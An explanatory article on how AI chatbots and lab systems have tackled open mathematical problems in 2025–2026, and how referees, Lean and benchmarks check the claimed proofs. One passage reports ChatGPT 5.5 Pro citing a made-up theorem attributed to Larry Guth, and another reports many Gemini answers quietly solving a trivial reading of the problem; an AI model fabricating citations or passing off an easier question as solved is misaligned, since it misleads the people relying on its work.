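# Solving open mathematical problems with AI chatbots, and checking the claimed solutions

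## Open problems, proofs and the tools used to check them

An open problem in mathematics is a question with no known published answer. Since late 2025, professors, students and hobbyists have put such problems to AI chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Some replies contained new theorems, some repeated solutions published decades earlier, and some read like proofs but were wrong. Anyone who gets a promising reply therefore has to check whether the result is new, whether it answers the question posed, and whether the reasoning holds. A machine can do nearly all of the work of checking the reasoning if the proof is written in a suitable computer language, but people who know the field still have to check whether the result is new and answers the question.

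### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

Some open problems are conjectures, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* defines as ideas that mathematicians believe but have not yet proved. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat made a famous conjecture that the formula 2^(2^n) + 1 always gives a prime, a number divisible only by 1 and itself. When n runs from 0 to 4, the formula gives 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, which are all prime.

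A proof is an argument that starts from accepted facts and reaches its conclusion by steps that cover every case. One example is the proof that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. Every odd number is one more than an even number, so the two can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, which is even because it is twice the whole number a + b + 1. Since a and b can be any whole numbers, the proof covers infinitely many pairs, which testing examples one by one could not do.

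A counterexample is a single case in which a conjecture fails, which is enough to disprove it. In 1732 Leonhard Euler found one for Fermat's guess that 2^(2^n) + 1 is always prime. At n = 5 the formula gives 4,294,967,297, which is 641 × 6,700,417. Those factors were hard to find, but anyone can check the multiplication. Other counterexamples are much harder to check. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the counterexample is an elaborate construction that uses tools from a distant branch of mathematics, and nine mathematicians commented on its correctness and importance in a companion paper.

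### How mathematicians accept a proof

Nearly all published proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose and leave out whatever an informed reader can fill in. A proof usually gains acceptance through a journal, whose editor sends the manuscript to one or more anonymous experts, called referees. The referees judge whether the result is new and interesting, then check for mistakes.

Referees check some parts of a proof more closely than others, as the number theorist Andrew Granville (2023) admits in *Accepted proofs*. When an argument follows a familiar pattern, an expert sees that it looks roughly right and concentrates on the places where it departs from the pattern. Granville spent weeks refereeing a 104-page paper in his own field and still saw no need to check every detail, because he had confidence in the authors' technique. The author remains responsible for the proof's correctness,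 however hard the referee worked.

Mathematicians do much of the sorting of reliable results from unreliable ones in conversation. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston recalled learning as a graduate student, through seminars and conversations, which results people relied on. Some published theorems were generally known to be false. Thurston thought that people are poor at checking a proof's formal correctness but quite good at sensing where it might be weak.

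Journal publication is neither necessary nor sufficient for mathematicians to accept a proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a forensic psychiatrist's history of how proofs gain acceptance, compares two cases. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. Other mathematicians accepted it after several teams had written long accounts that filled in the argument. A refereed journal published Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture in 2021, but most specialists still do not accept it, because Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had reported a gap in 2018 that in their view no small change could repair.

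Refereeing sometimes catches a serious error, as it did with the gap in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took a year to repair. But Wiles's proof was read by the top experts in the world. In ordinary papers, errors get through because referees trust the familiar parts of an argument. Daniel Biss published work on topology in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the strictest journals, and a mistake in one proposition invalidated the main result.

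In Granville's experience, errors in important results usually surface when somebody uses them. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim announced a major advance on small gaps between primes. They had written out the novel part in full but only sketched some technical lemmas (auxiliary results). The lemmas resembled known ones, and the experts believed them. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan then pushed the method further and found that it gave infinitely many pairs of primes at most 16 apart. That was suspiciously close to the twin prime conjecture, which concerns pairs exactly 2 apart. They traced the result back to one lemma and found a counterexample to it. Goldston and Yildirim later found a correct version with Janos Pintz.

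*Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) includes flawed proofs that were later repaired, flawed proofs of statements that others later proved by a different route, and a flawed argument by Hans Rademacher for a result that still had no correct proof. Nobody knows how common undiscovered errors are. Rivin's *From Euler to Today* (2025) describes an automated search for errors in more than 65,000 papers from arXiv, the server where mathematicians post manuscripts. The search flagged between 3.6 and 13.6 percent of them, depending on the field. These figures are only a rough indication, because a program made the judgments and some of the papers had not been refereed.

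Experienced readers also judge proofs by their style. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) lists cues such as the quality of the exposition and care with edge cases. These cues are less useful for a chatbot's argument, which looks convincing whether or not it is right. Terence Tao of UCLA pointed out in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and that AI has made writing quality an unreliable signal.

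### The Erdős problems

Many of the problems that people have tried on chatbots come from Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996. He posed thousands of questions, most of them about whole numbers, ways of arranging and counting things, or networks. He offered prizes for some of them, from $10 to several thousand dollars. A foundation still pays these prizes, but only after a reputable journal has published the solution.

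Erdős's questions were scattered across more than 1,500 papers and many letters until Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in early 2023. He launched a website, erdosproblems.com, using code written by ChatGPT, gave each problem its own page, and reworded statements he found unclear. In August 2025 he added comments, and people began discussing the problems there. One of the most active contributors, Wouter van Doorn, works for a customer-support company and successfully defended a partial solution on the site against Tao's objections. AI companies also took an interest, because a single list of unsolved questions that vary widely in difficulty is a convenient test for a model.

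On 31 October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. By August 2026, Quanta Magazine counted 565 solved and 652 open, and a snapshot of 17 October in *Erdős problems in the AI era* had 576 resolved and 645 open or unresolved. The number of open problems fell so little because the list grew over that year. Not every change from "open" to "solved" marks a new theorem, because the label also changes when somebody finds a proof in an old paper.

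Under each open problem, Erdős Problems carries a disclaimer in which Bloom explains that the status is his current belief and that he may be unaware of a solution in the literature. In his answers to frequent questions, he tells readers not to assume that an "unsolved" problem is in fact unsolved. By February 2026 the site took its labels from a wiki that other people can edit, as Bloom explained in a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, so the status no longer reflects his belief alone.

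A problem listed as open on Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems site may already have been solved. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe using the model to search for earlier work, which led them to published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. An open problem may also be partly solved. Problem 12 has three parts, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom's selection of the hardest-looking problems, records that the problem stayed open after two of them had been settled.

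The label "open" doesn't indicate how hard a problem is. Many of the problems that AI has solved were obscure, and mathematicians had forgotten them until the website brought them back to attention. Simple variations on well-known techniques were enough to solve them. Others it has solved, like the unit distance problem, are ones that strong mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Three ways of using AI on a problem

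News reports often fail to distinguish three different ways of working. In chat use, a person gives a problem to a publicly available model in conversation, without custom software. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college without a degree, started giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems this way in December 2025. Bloom was surprised that, until the spring of 2026, most new results on his site came from hobbyists and undergraduates like them, and few from the AI companies.

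In expert-guided work, which can last for months, a specialist chooses the line of attack and the model supplies much of the technique. In the autumn of 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, worked this way with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had planned to work on the problem since he was a student. He wanted to carry over a method known to work in a simpler, analogous setting, and he steered Claude towards it. Claude then proposed a decisive choice in the construction and handled areas of mathematics that he had not mastered. Someone without his training would not have known to write the same prompts.

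A lab system is an unreleased model, or a large group of AI agents (copies of a model that act on their own over many steps), that an AI company runs on a problem. The most extreme example is OpenAI's solution of a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Shepherd (2026), *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, summarises the company's account, in which the successful group ran about 10,000 agents of an internal model at once, reached a proposed solution in 88 hours, and took another 17 to formalise and verify it. Anthropic's internal run on the Riemann hypothesis was smaller. It did not prove the hypothesis but gave a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Scientific American reports that 650 ideas failed, 60 subordinate agents vetted the approaches, and the human supervisors did little beyond telling the model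 to keep going.

People at home can't repeat such a run, so a lab's success is weak evidence of what a chatbot subscription can do in the same month. The methods do overlap, though. Price used to repeatedly paste one chatbot's solution into a new conversation and ask for a check, and the companies' own systems automate much the same loop.

### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

Some proofs are too long or complex for referees to check completely. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof consisted of about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computer files. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not check all the computations. Hales therefore started a project to write a formal proof, in a computer language that lets a program check every step. The project finished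 in 2014.

The language most mathematicians now use for this is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. Here is a complete theorem in it, close to one in the encyclopaedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem `swap` and introduces p and q as arbitrary propositions, meaning claims that may be true or false. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies", so the formal statement, which is the part before `:=`, is that if "p and q" holds, then "q and p" holds too. Everything after `:=` is the proof. It takes any proof h of "p and q" and combines the right half, which proves q, with the left half, which proves p, in that order to prove "q and p". If the author forgets to swap the halves and writes `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`, Lean reports an error, because the first half must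 prove q and `h.left` proves p.

The two parts are independent. If `by grind` replaces the second line, a search procedure inside Lean finds a proof of the same statement. If `sorry` replaces it, Lean accepts the statement but warns that the proof is missing. Open problems are written in Lean this way, with `sorry` where the proof should go.

The kernel, a small program inside Lean, makes the final check of a proof, accepting or rejecting each step. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It makes no difference whether a Fields medallist, a search procedure or a chatbot wrote the proof. Users can also export the proof and recheck it with independently written checkers.

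Fukui describes how this strictness exposed a gap in an argument written in ordinary prose. In sixty pages, Fukui had argued that no 3 × 3 magic square (a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum) consists of nine different square numbers. One step relied on certain polynomials not being squares of other polynomials, but the argument needed their values never to be square numbers. The first condition does not imply the second: t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. Rebuilding the argument in Lean with the help of AI agents forced Fukui to state the missing claim separately, and only then did it become clear that the sixty pages did not prove it.

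The `swap` theorem needs only logic, but serious mathematics also needs definitions of objects such as primes, graphs and integrals. These are in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of more than a million lines. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London trusts Mathlib because human experts check what goes into it (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, Xena, 2026). Mathlib contained a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge had a proof, so nobody had to rely on his wording of the problem.

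According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel's acceptance of a proof means that it follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. If a definition is wrong, or the statement differs from the question on Bloom's page, the kernel will accept a correct proof of something else, which is largely why the later tests of Lean code exist. Acceptance doesn't show that a result is important either. In Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University gives the example that Lean will certify 17 + 18 = 35. By 17 October 2026 the Erdős database recorded solutions in Lean for 318 of its 1,221 problems.

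## What people have solved with public chatbots

People have proved new theorems with the help of public chatbots. Most are small results in number theory and combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging things), often answering questions that few specialists had worked on. Two results from 2026 are more significant. In April, a 23-year-old without advanced training got ChatGPT to produce a proof of a 1966 conjecture that specialists had failed to prove. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic used an already public Claude model to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem from 1939.

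### Who is asking

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price began with the free version of ChatGPT and picked problems at random from Thomas Bloom's site, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. An AI researcher later gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, so Barreto helps him find people who can.

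Professors often started with literature searches. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought Erdős problem 339 looked too easy to be open, and ChatGPT gave him a reference to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that by February 2026 AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved", mostly by finding old papers. But Andrew Sutherland of MIT objected to calling the models search engines, because once or twice a chatbot had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

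Sawhney also used GPT-5 Pro on problem 848, which was still unsolved. His prompt built on comments that van Doorn and two others had left on the site. The model supplied the key step, but its attempts to sharpen the resulting bound contained many errors. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, he and Mark Sellke describe the final proof as the model's step with human mathematics before and after it.

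The broadest figures for 2026 come from *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026), which used an OpenAI model to search all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August for statements about the use of AI. The model found such statements in 3,575 papers. In 1,712 of these, the authors credited AI with a substantive contribution beyond editing or coding, most often help in constructing a proof. The share of all papers with such a credit rose from 1.39 percent in March to 14.09 percent in August.

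These figures count only disclosed use, so they probably understate how much mathematicians use AI. Part of the rise could also come from increased disclosure, since 16 mathematicians published a declaration in June calling on researchers to disclose their use of AI. The figures also don't separate conversations with a chatbot from more elaborate software. The substantive share varied widely between fields, with 11.7 percent in combinatorics and 1.9 percent in numerical analysis, the study of methods for approximate computation.

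The 1,712 papers refer to 717 named open problems. Jin and colleagues classed 510 of these problems as fully resolved, 329 by a proof and 181 by a disproof, based on the text of the papers. Nobody checked the mathematics for this count, so it measures only how many solutions people are claiming.

### Problem 728: a new result by known methods

Problem 728 concerns factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Erdős and three co-authors asked how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. The question has easy answers if a and b may be very large, so the interesting version requires both to stay below some fixed fraction of n. The answer, found in January 2026, is that for infinitely many n the gap can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n.

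*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives a dated account of how this happened. On 4 January Barreto announced a proof that GPT-5.2 Pro had written in ordinary prose and Aristotle, a tool made by the company Harmonic, had turned into a formal proof in Lean. The wording of the problem on Bloom's site was vague at the time, and people discussing it there agreed that Barreto had settled only one reading. The next day he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had agreed on. The reply was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version.

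Barreto's part was to choose the problem, pass on the agreed version and run the tools. Some readers thought the second prompt drew on a human's mathematical observation, but he explained that it did not. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that Terence Tao then described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback, and that Aristotle automatically repaired minor errors in GPT-5.2 Pro's proof.

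The proof begins by setting n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k. The requirement then becomes that one binomial coefficient (the number of ways to choose some number of objects from a larger collection) divides another. The one being divided is the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of times a prime p divides this number equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For m = 3 there are 20 ways, and 20 = 2² × 5. In base 2, 3 is written 11, and 11 + 11 takes two carries. In base 5, 3 + 3 takes one. In base 3, the sum is 10 + 10, which takes none, and 3 does not divide 20.

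So the proof needs a number m that produces many carries in base p for every prime p up to 2k, and none of the numbers m + 1, ..., m + k may be divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. Primes above 2k cause no trouble. Any base-p digit of at least p/2 forces a carry, and on average at least a third of the digits are that large, so a typical m has plenty of carries. The proof counts the numbers between M and 2M that fail either condition for some prime. For large M, not every number in the interval fails, so at least one suitable m is left.

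A forum participant with a good record of finding earlier solutions searched the literature for this one and found nothing. The method was less new than the result, since Carl Pomerance had used the same idea about carries to study related questions in 2015. When people on the site asked him about the new proof, he replied on 11 January that modifying his own argument should give a similar result, and he then wrote it up. In the same week, AI tools solved problems 729 and 401, which also follow from variations on the argument. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, classes 728 as open but minor.

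Tao warned against reading much into the age of such a problem, since a problem can stay open for fifty years without people working on it that whole time.

### Problem 1196: a first step that experts had not tried

Specialists had tried to solve problem 1196, which is about primitive sets. A primitive set is a collection of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as the primes or the numbers from 100 to 199. Erdős scored each primitive set by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members a. He conjectured that the primes have the highest possible score, about 1.64, and Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford University, proved this in his doctoral thesis in 2022.

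In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the highest possible score falls towards 1 as the smallest member of the set grows. The best bound Lichtman could prove was about 1.399.

Price knew none of this history when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on a Monday afternoon in April 2026. The model produced its proof from that single prompt. Price thought it looked right and sent it to Barreto, who saw its importance and notified experts. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw proof was quite poor and that an expert had to sift through it to understand its argument. He and Tao then wrote a shorter version.

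The idea uses chains of divisors, such as 12, 4, 2, 1. Each number in a chain is divided by one of its factors to get the next, until the chain reaches 1. Every number in a chain divides the ones before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. Suppose a random process builds chains so that each large number n appears with probability close to 1/(n log n). The probabilities for the members of a primitive set add up to at most 1, because no chain contains two of them. These probabilities are almost exactly the terms of Erdős's score, so the score of a primitive set of large numbers can be at most slightly above 1.

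The method depends on the rule for choosing the next number in the chain. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem started with the same sequence of moves, and that they "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". With hindsight, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) finds one rule implicit in much of the earlier literature, always dividing by the largest prime factor. Starting from 12, this rule gives 4, then 2, then 1, with no randomness.

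GPT-5.4 Pro's proof led to a different rule, which divides n by each prime power p^k among its factors with probability log p / log n. For example, it divides 12 by 3 about 44 percent of the time, by 2 about 28 percent and by 4 about 28 percent. The probabilities add up to one because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, so log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. The weights come from the von Mangoldt function, which is standard elsewhere in the study of primes. Lichtman had already noticed that a version of the 1966 conjecture suited to the largest-prime rule is false by a factor of about 1.78, which helps to explain why changing the rule helped.

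The May 2026 paper has eight authors, including Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao. They say that earlier work seems to have overlooked the method since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. A second run, similar to the first and without human guidance, proved another conjecture from 1966, problem 1217. For a new, shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem, people supplied the idea of following chains downwards and suggested two of the auxiliary results, with GPT-5.4 Pro assisting. The authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs themselves, starting from the model's proofs.

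Of the results that people without specialist training have obtained from a chatbot, this is the best evidence that a single prompt can produce a new idea. But Tao thinks the problem was perhaps easier than expected and that some kind of mental block had kept people from seeing it.

### What changed in May 2026

Before May, hobbyists were ahead of the AI companies, which had surprised Bloom. The companies had been trying too. In January a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems marked open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

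On 20 May OpenAI announced its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a far more important problem than those the hobbyists had solved. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended it without hesitation, and that no earlier AI-generated proof came close. Within weeks mathematicians had improved on the result. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

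OpenAI announced ten further advances on 1 August from an unreleased model called Astra, and in October it published 722 manuscripts by an internal model. Quanta Magazine reports that Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, has stopped trying to solve them because he sees no point now that AI can.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The most famous conjecture that a public model has helped settle is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. For a single number, x² is one such map. It sends both 3 and −3 to 9, so it cannot be undone, and its slope, 2x, is zero at x = 0. A polynomial whose slope is a nonzero constant is a straight line, such as 5x + 1, and is easy to undo.

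With more variables, the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope and measures how much the map stretches space near each point. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, states the conjecture that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

On 19 July Levent Alpöge posted on X a map in three variables. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. He thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for asking about the problem, and said the model Claude Fable 5 had worked on it during the World Cup final.

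Anthropic had released that model to the public on 9 June, about six weeks earlier. Alpöge was far from a typical user. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, points out that he had spent a decade using algorithms on exactly this kind of problem. He also works for Anthropic.

Little is known about how he and the model found the map. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote in September that apart from the name of the model, it was not at all clear to him how the map was found. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the prompt contained encouragement similar to "keep going" or "believe in yourself". These details don't show whether an ordinary conversation was enough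 or the model worked for hours with other software.

Mathew regretted that people could check the map without learning why the conjecture fails. Mathematicians supplied much of the explanation themselves. Within four days, one had found an infinite family of similar maps, and another had explained the counterexample geometrically, using the tangent lines of a plane curve. Van den Essen then worked out how to find such a map with elementary mathematics and no AI. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, the case Liu says experts mostly care about.

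### Results since September 2026

People have continued to get new results from released models. *A negative answer to Erdős Problem #786* (2026), posted in September, is an example from Bloom's list. Its author credits OpenAI's GPT models and Claude with substantial help developing the proofs and writing them in Lean, and takes full responsibility for the content.

*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao 2026, revised in November) builds on the Jacobian result by constructing explicit maps in three, four and five dimensions. Gao, a mathematician at Clemson University, says that the main idea and framework are his and that Claude Fable 5 assisted with the proofs and the writing. This division of labour resembles Sawhney's more than Price's.

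Researchers have also gone beyond chat by building their own software around released models. One program, Pharos, organises many copies of a model like a research group with a supervisor. Liu, who collaborates with its developers, reports a test on the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in algebraic geometry for which they wanted a new proof. GPT-6 Astra on its own found none, even with expert guidance, but Pharos running the same model produced one in 20 hours. Liu chose the comparisons to illustrate what the software adds, so they may overstate its benefit.

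### The year's famous solutions by route

The table lists the two Erdős problems solved through chat alongside the best-known results of 2026. Most of the dates and credits come from Liu. OpenAI released the other two solutions itself. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses the proof in *The Mathocalypse*. The other is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts (2026) describes the disproof in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*

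| Result | Month in 2026 | Route | Model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728 | January | Public chat, then a formal proof tool | GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle; Barreto and Price |
| Erdős problem 1196 | April | Public chat, one prompt | GPT-5.4 Pro; Price |
| Unit distance conjecture disproved | May | Lab system | OpenAI internal model |
| Jacobian conjecture disproved in three or more dimensions | July | Public model, expert user; details unpublished | Claude Fable 5; Alpöge |
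| Hadamard matrix of order 668 (a grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually perpendicular) | August | Expert-guided | Claude; Alpöge and two colleagues |
| Complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere | August | Expert-guided, unreleased model | Internal version of Claude; Alpöge |
| Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force: solutions can break down | September | Lab system | OpenAI; about 10,000 agents |
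| Unique Games Conjecture proved | October | Lab system | OpenAI |
| Riemann hypothesis proved | November | Expert-guided | Claude; Alpöge |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture disproved | November | Lab system | OpenAI |

The table gives little reason to expect that a single chat query will settle a famous conjecture. Price's prompt solved a problem that specialists had tried, but it was one of more than a thousand on Bloom's list, and most people outside number theory had never heard of it. The closest case is the Jacobian conjecture, where the user was an expert. Its answer was also easy to check, because a computer can test each candidate map by direct calculation and discard the wrong ones. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to deal with infinitely many cases at once, and Alpöge's formal version runs to about 17 million lines.

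Even a partial result can take a lot of computation. In Anthropic's internal run on the Riemann hypothesis, the model produced 31 million tokens (fragments of words) of output over two sessions, and raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Jarred Sumner, the employee who prompted it, is not a mathematician and left the mathematical choices to the model, so a new result does not always require expert guidance. But a single reply in a chat window uses only a tiny fraction of that computation.

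The table also leaves out failed attempts, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that any one attempt will succeed. It will soon be out of date, because the companies later release their stronger models. OpenAI had not yet released Astra when it announced its ten advances on 1 August, but by September Pharos's developers were using GPT-6 Astra.

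## How often attempts succeed, and how far to trust an unchecked claim

News reports cover the problems AI has solved, so they give little idea of how many attempts failed. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Tom Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom, quotes Terence Tao's 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." A few groups have published how many problems they tried as well as how many they solved. Their success rates vary from under 1 percent to 90 percent, largely because they chose different problems and counted different things as solutions.

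### Runs over long lists of problems

In December 2025 Google DeepMind gave the 700 Erdős problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary prose and includes an AI verifier that looks for mistakes in them. The verifier passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians checked these, and *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the 200 they could definitely mark as right or wrong. Of those, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 were based on a different reading of the wording, which often made the problem trivial.

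Feng and colleagues classed five of the 13 as new solutions to all or part of a problem, and eight as solutions already in the literature. They warned that the count of new solutions could only fall as people found older proofs. Liu counts four open problems solved. The team's experts thought that none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of graduate exercises.

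In a second study, published in May 2026, DeepMind accepted only formal proofs. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes the system, which keeps a pool of unfinished Lean proofs that compile but have gaps marked `sorry`. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro pick a proof from the pool, change it and read Lean's output. They can pass a single gap to AlphaProof, a program specialised for finding Lean proofs. The search ends when a version has no gaps and passes a final validation.

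DeepMind ran this system on 353 Erdős problem statements that contributors to an open-source library had written in Lean. It resolved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars a problem. The nine statements belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four unambiguously resolved. Two others remain open because the system settled only some of the parts or a variant. DeepMind also tried 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference database of number sequences, and resolved 44. Much of the system's machinery may have been unnecessary, since according to *Eureka* (2026), a basic loop in which a model writes Lean code and revises it after each failed check matched the nine Erdős successes, though it cost more on the hardest problems.

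*FrontierMath Erdős* is a harder test, because Bloom picked its 68 conjectures for their difficulty and interest. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human guidance. They had to produce a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models (two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable) solved none.

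Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts and larger budgets. It solved three more conjectures, and the total bill passed $220,000. One of the three was problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with n members is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and GPT-6 Astra disproved this.

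OpenAI at first published only its successes. In its August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company said the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

In October OpenAI said that an internal model had worked on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI organised the resulting 722 manuscripts into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) calculated that OpenAI was claiming full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27 percent. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or about 6 percent of the problems tried. The claimed solutions include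 90 of the top 500 problems in an AI-made ranking of open problems across mathematics. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October.

The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI's earlier attempt at the Navier–Stokes problem cost millions. If failed attempts used as much computation as successful ones, each of the 372 groups cost between about $1,000 and $11,000. The upper end is close to Adamczewski and Bloom's estimate of about $10,000 per solution in their own test. But OpenAI released its prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot tell how much human guidance went into the others.

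### First Proof

A model that solves a listed problem may be repeating a published proof. To rule this out, eleven mathematicians started First Proof, which tests AI on questions that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted the first ten questions in *First Proof* in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. Anyone could take part, and nobody formally graded the models' answers or verified that the models had worked without human help.

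OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it judged that at least five of the answers were probably correct. OpenAI employs research mathematicians, but within days of producing the answers it had accepted one as correct that it later judged wrong.

The organisers ran the second round themselves, and *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in June. The organisers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, prompted once per problem, and three harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and check their work. Thirty expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning a specialist could make any mathematical correction without another review.

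Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five of the ten problems and cost $117 in total. ProofCouncil, a harness that mainly used the same model, passed on six of the nine it answered and cost about $3,200. No system made substantial progress on the fourth problem, by the geometer Larry Guth. In its claimed proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, and attributed it to an earlier paper of Guth's that contains no such theorem.

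In the third round, in October, First Proof (2026) gave negative scores for wrong answers to encourage systems to return nothing when they had no proof. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten new problems for $36. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra and several other models, solved nine for $1,888. Together, the systems solved all ten. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores of the other three. Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, submitted only five answers and got three right. MerLean, an academic harness, solved four problems. Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

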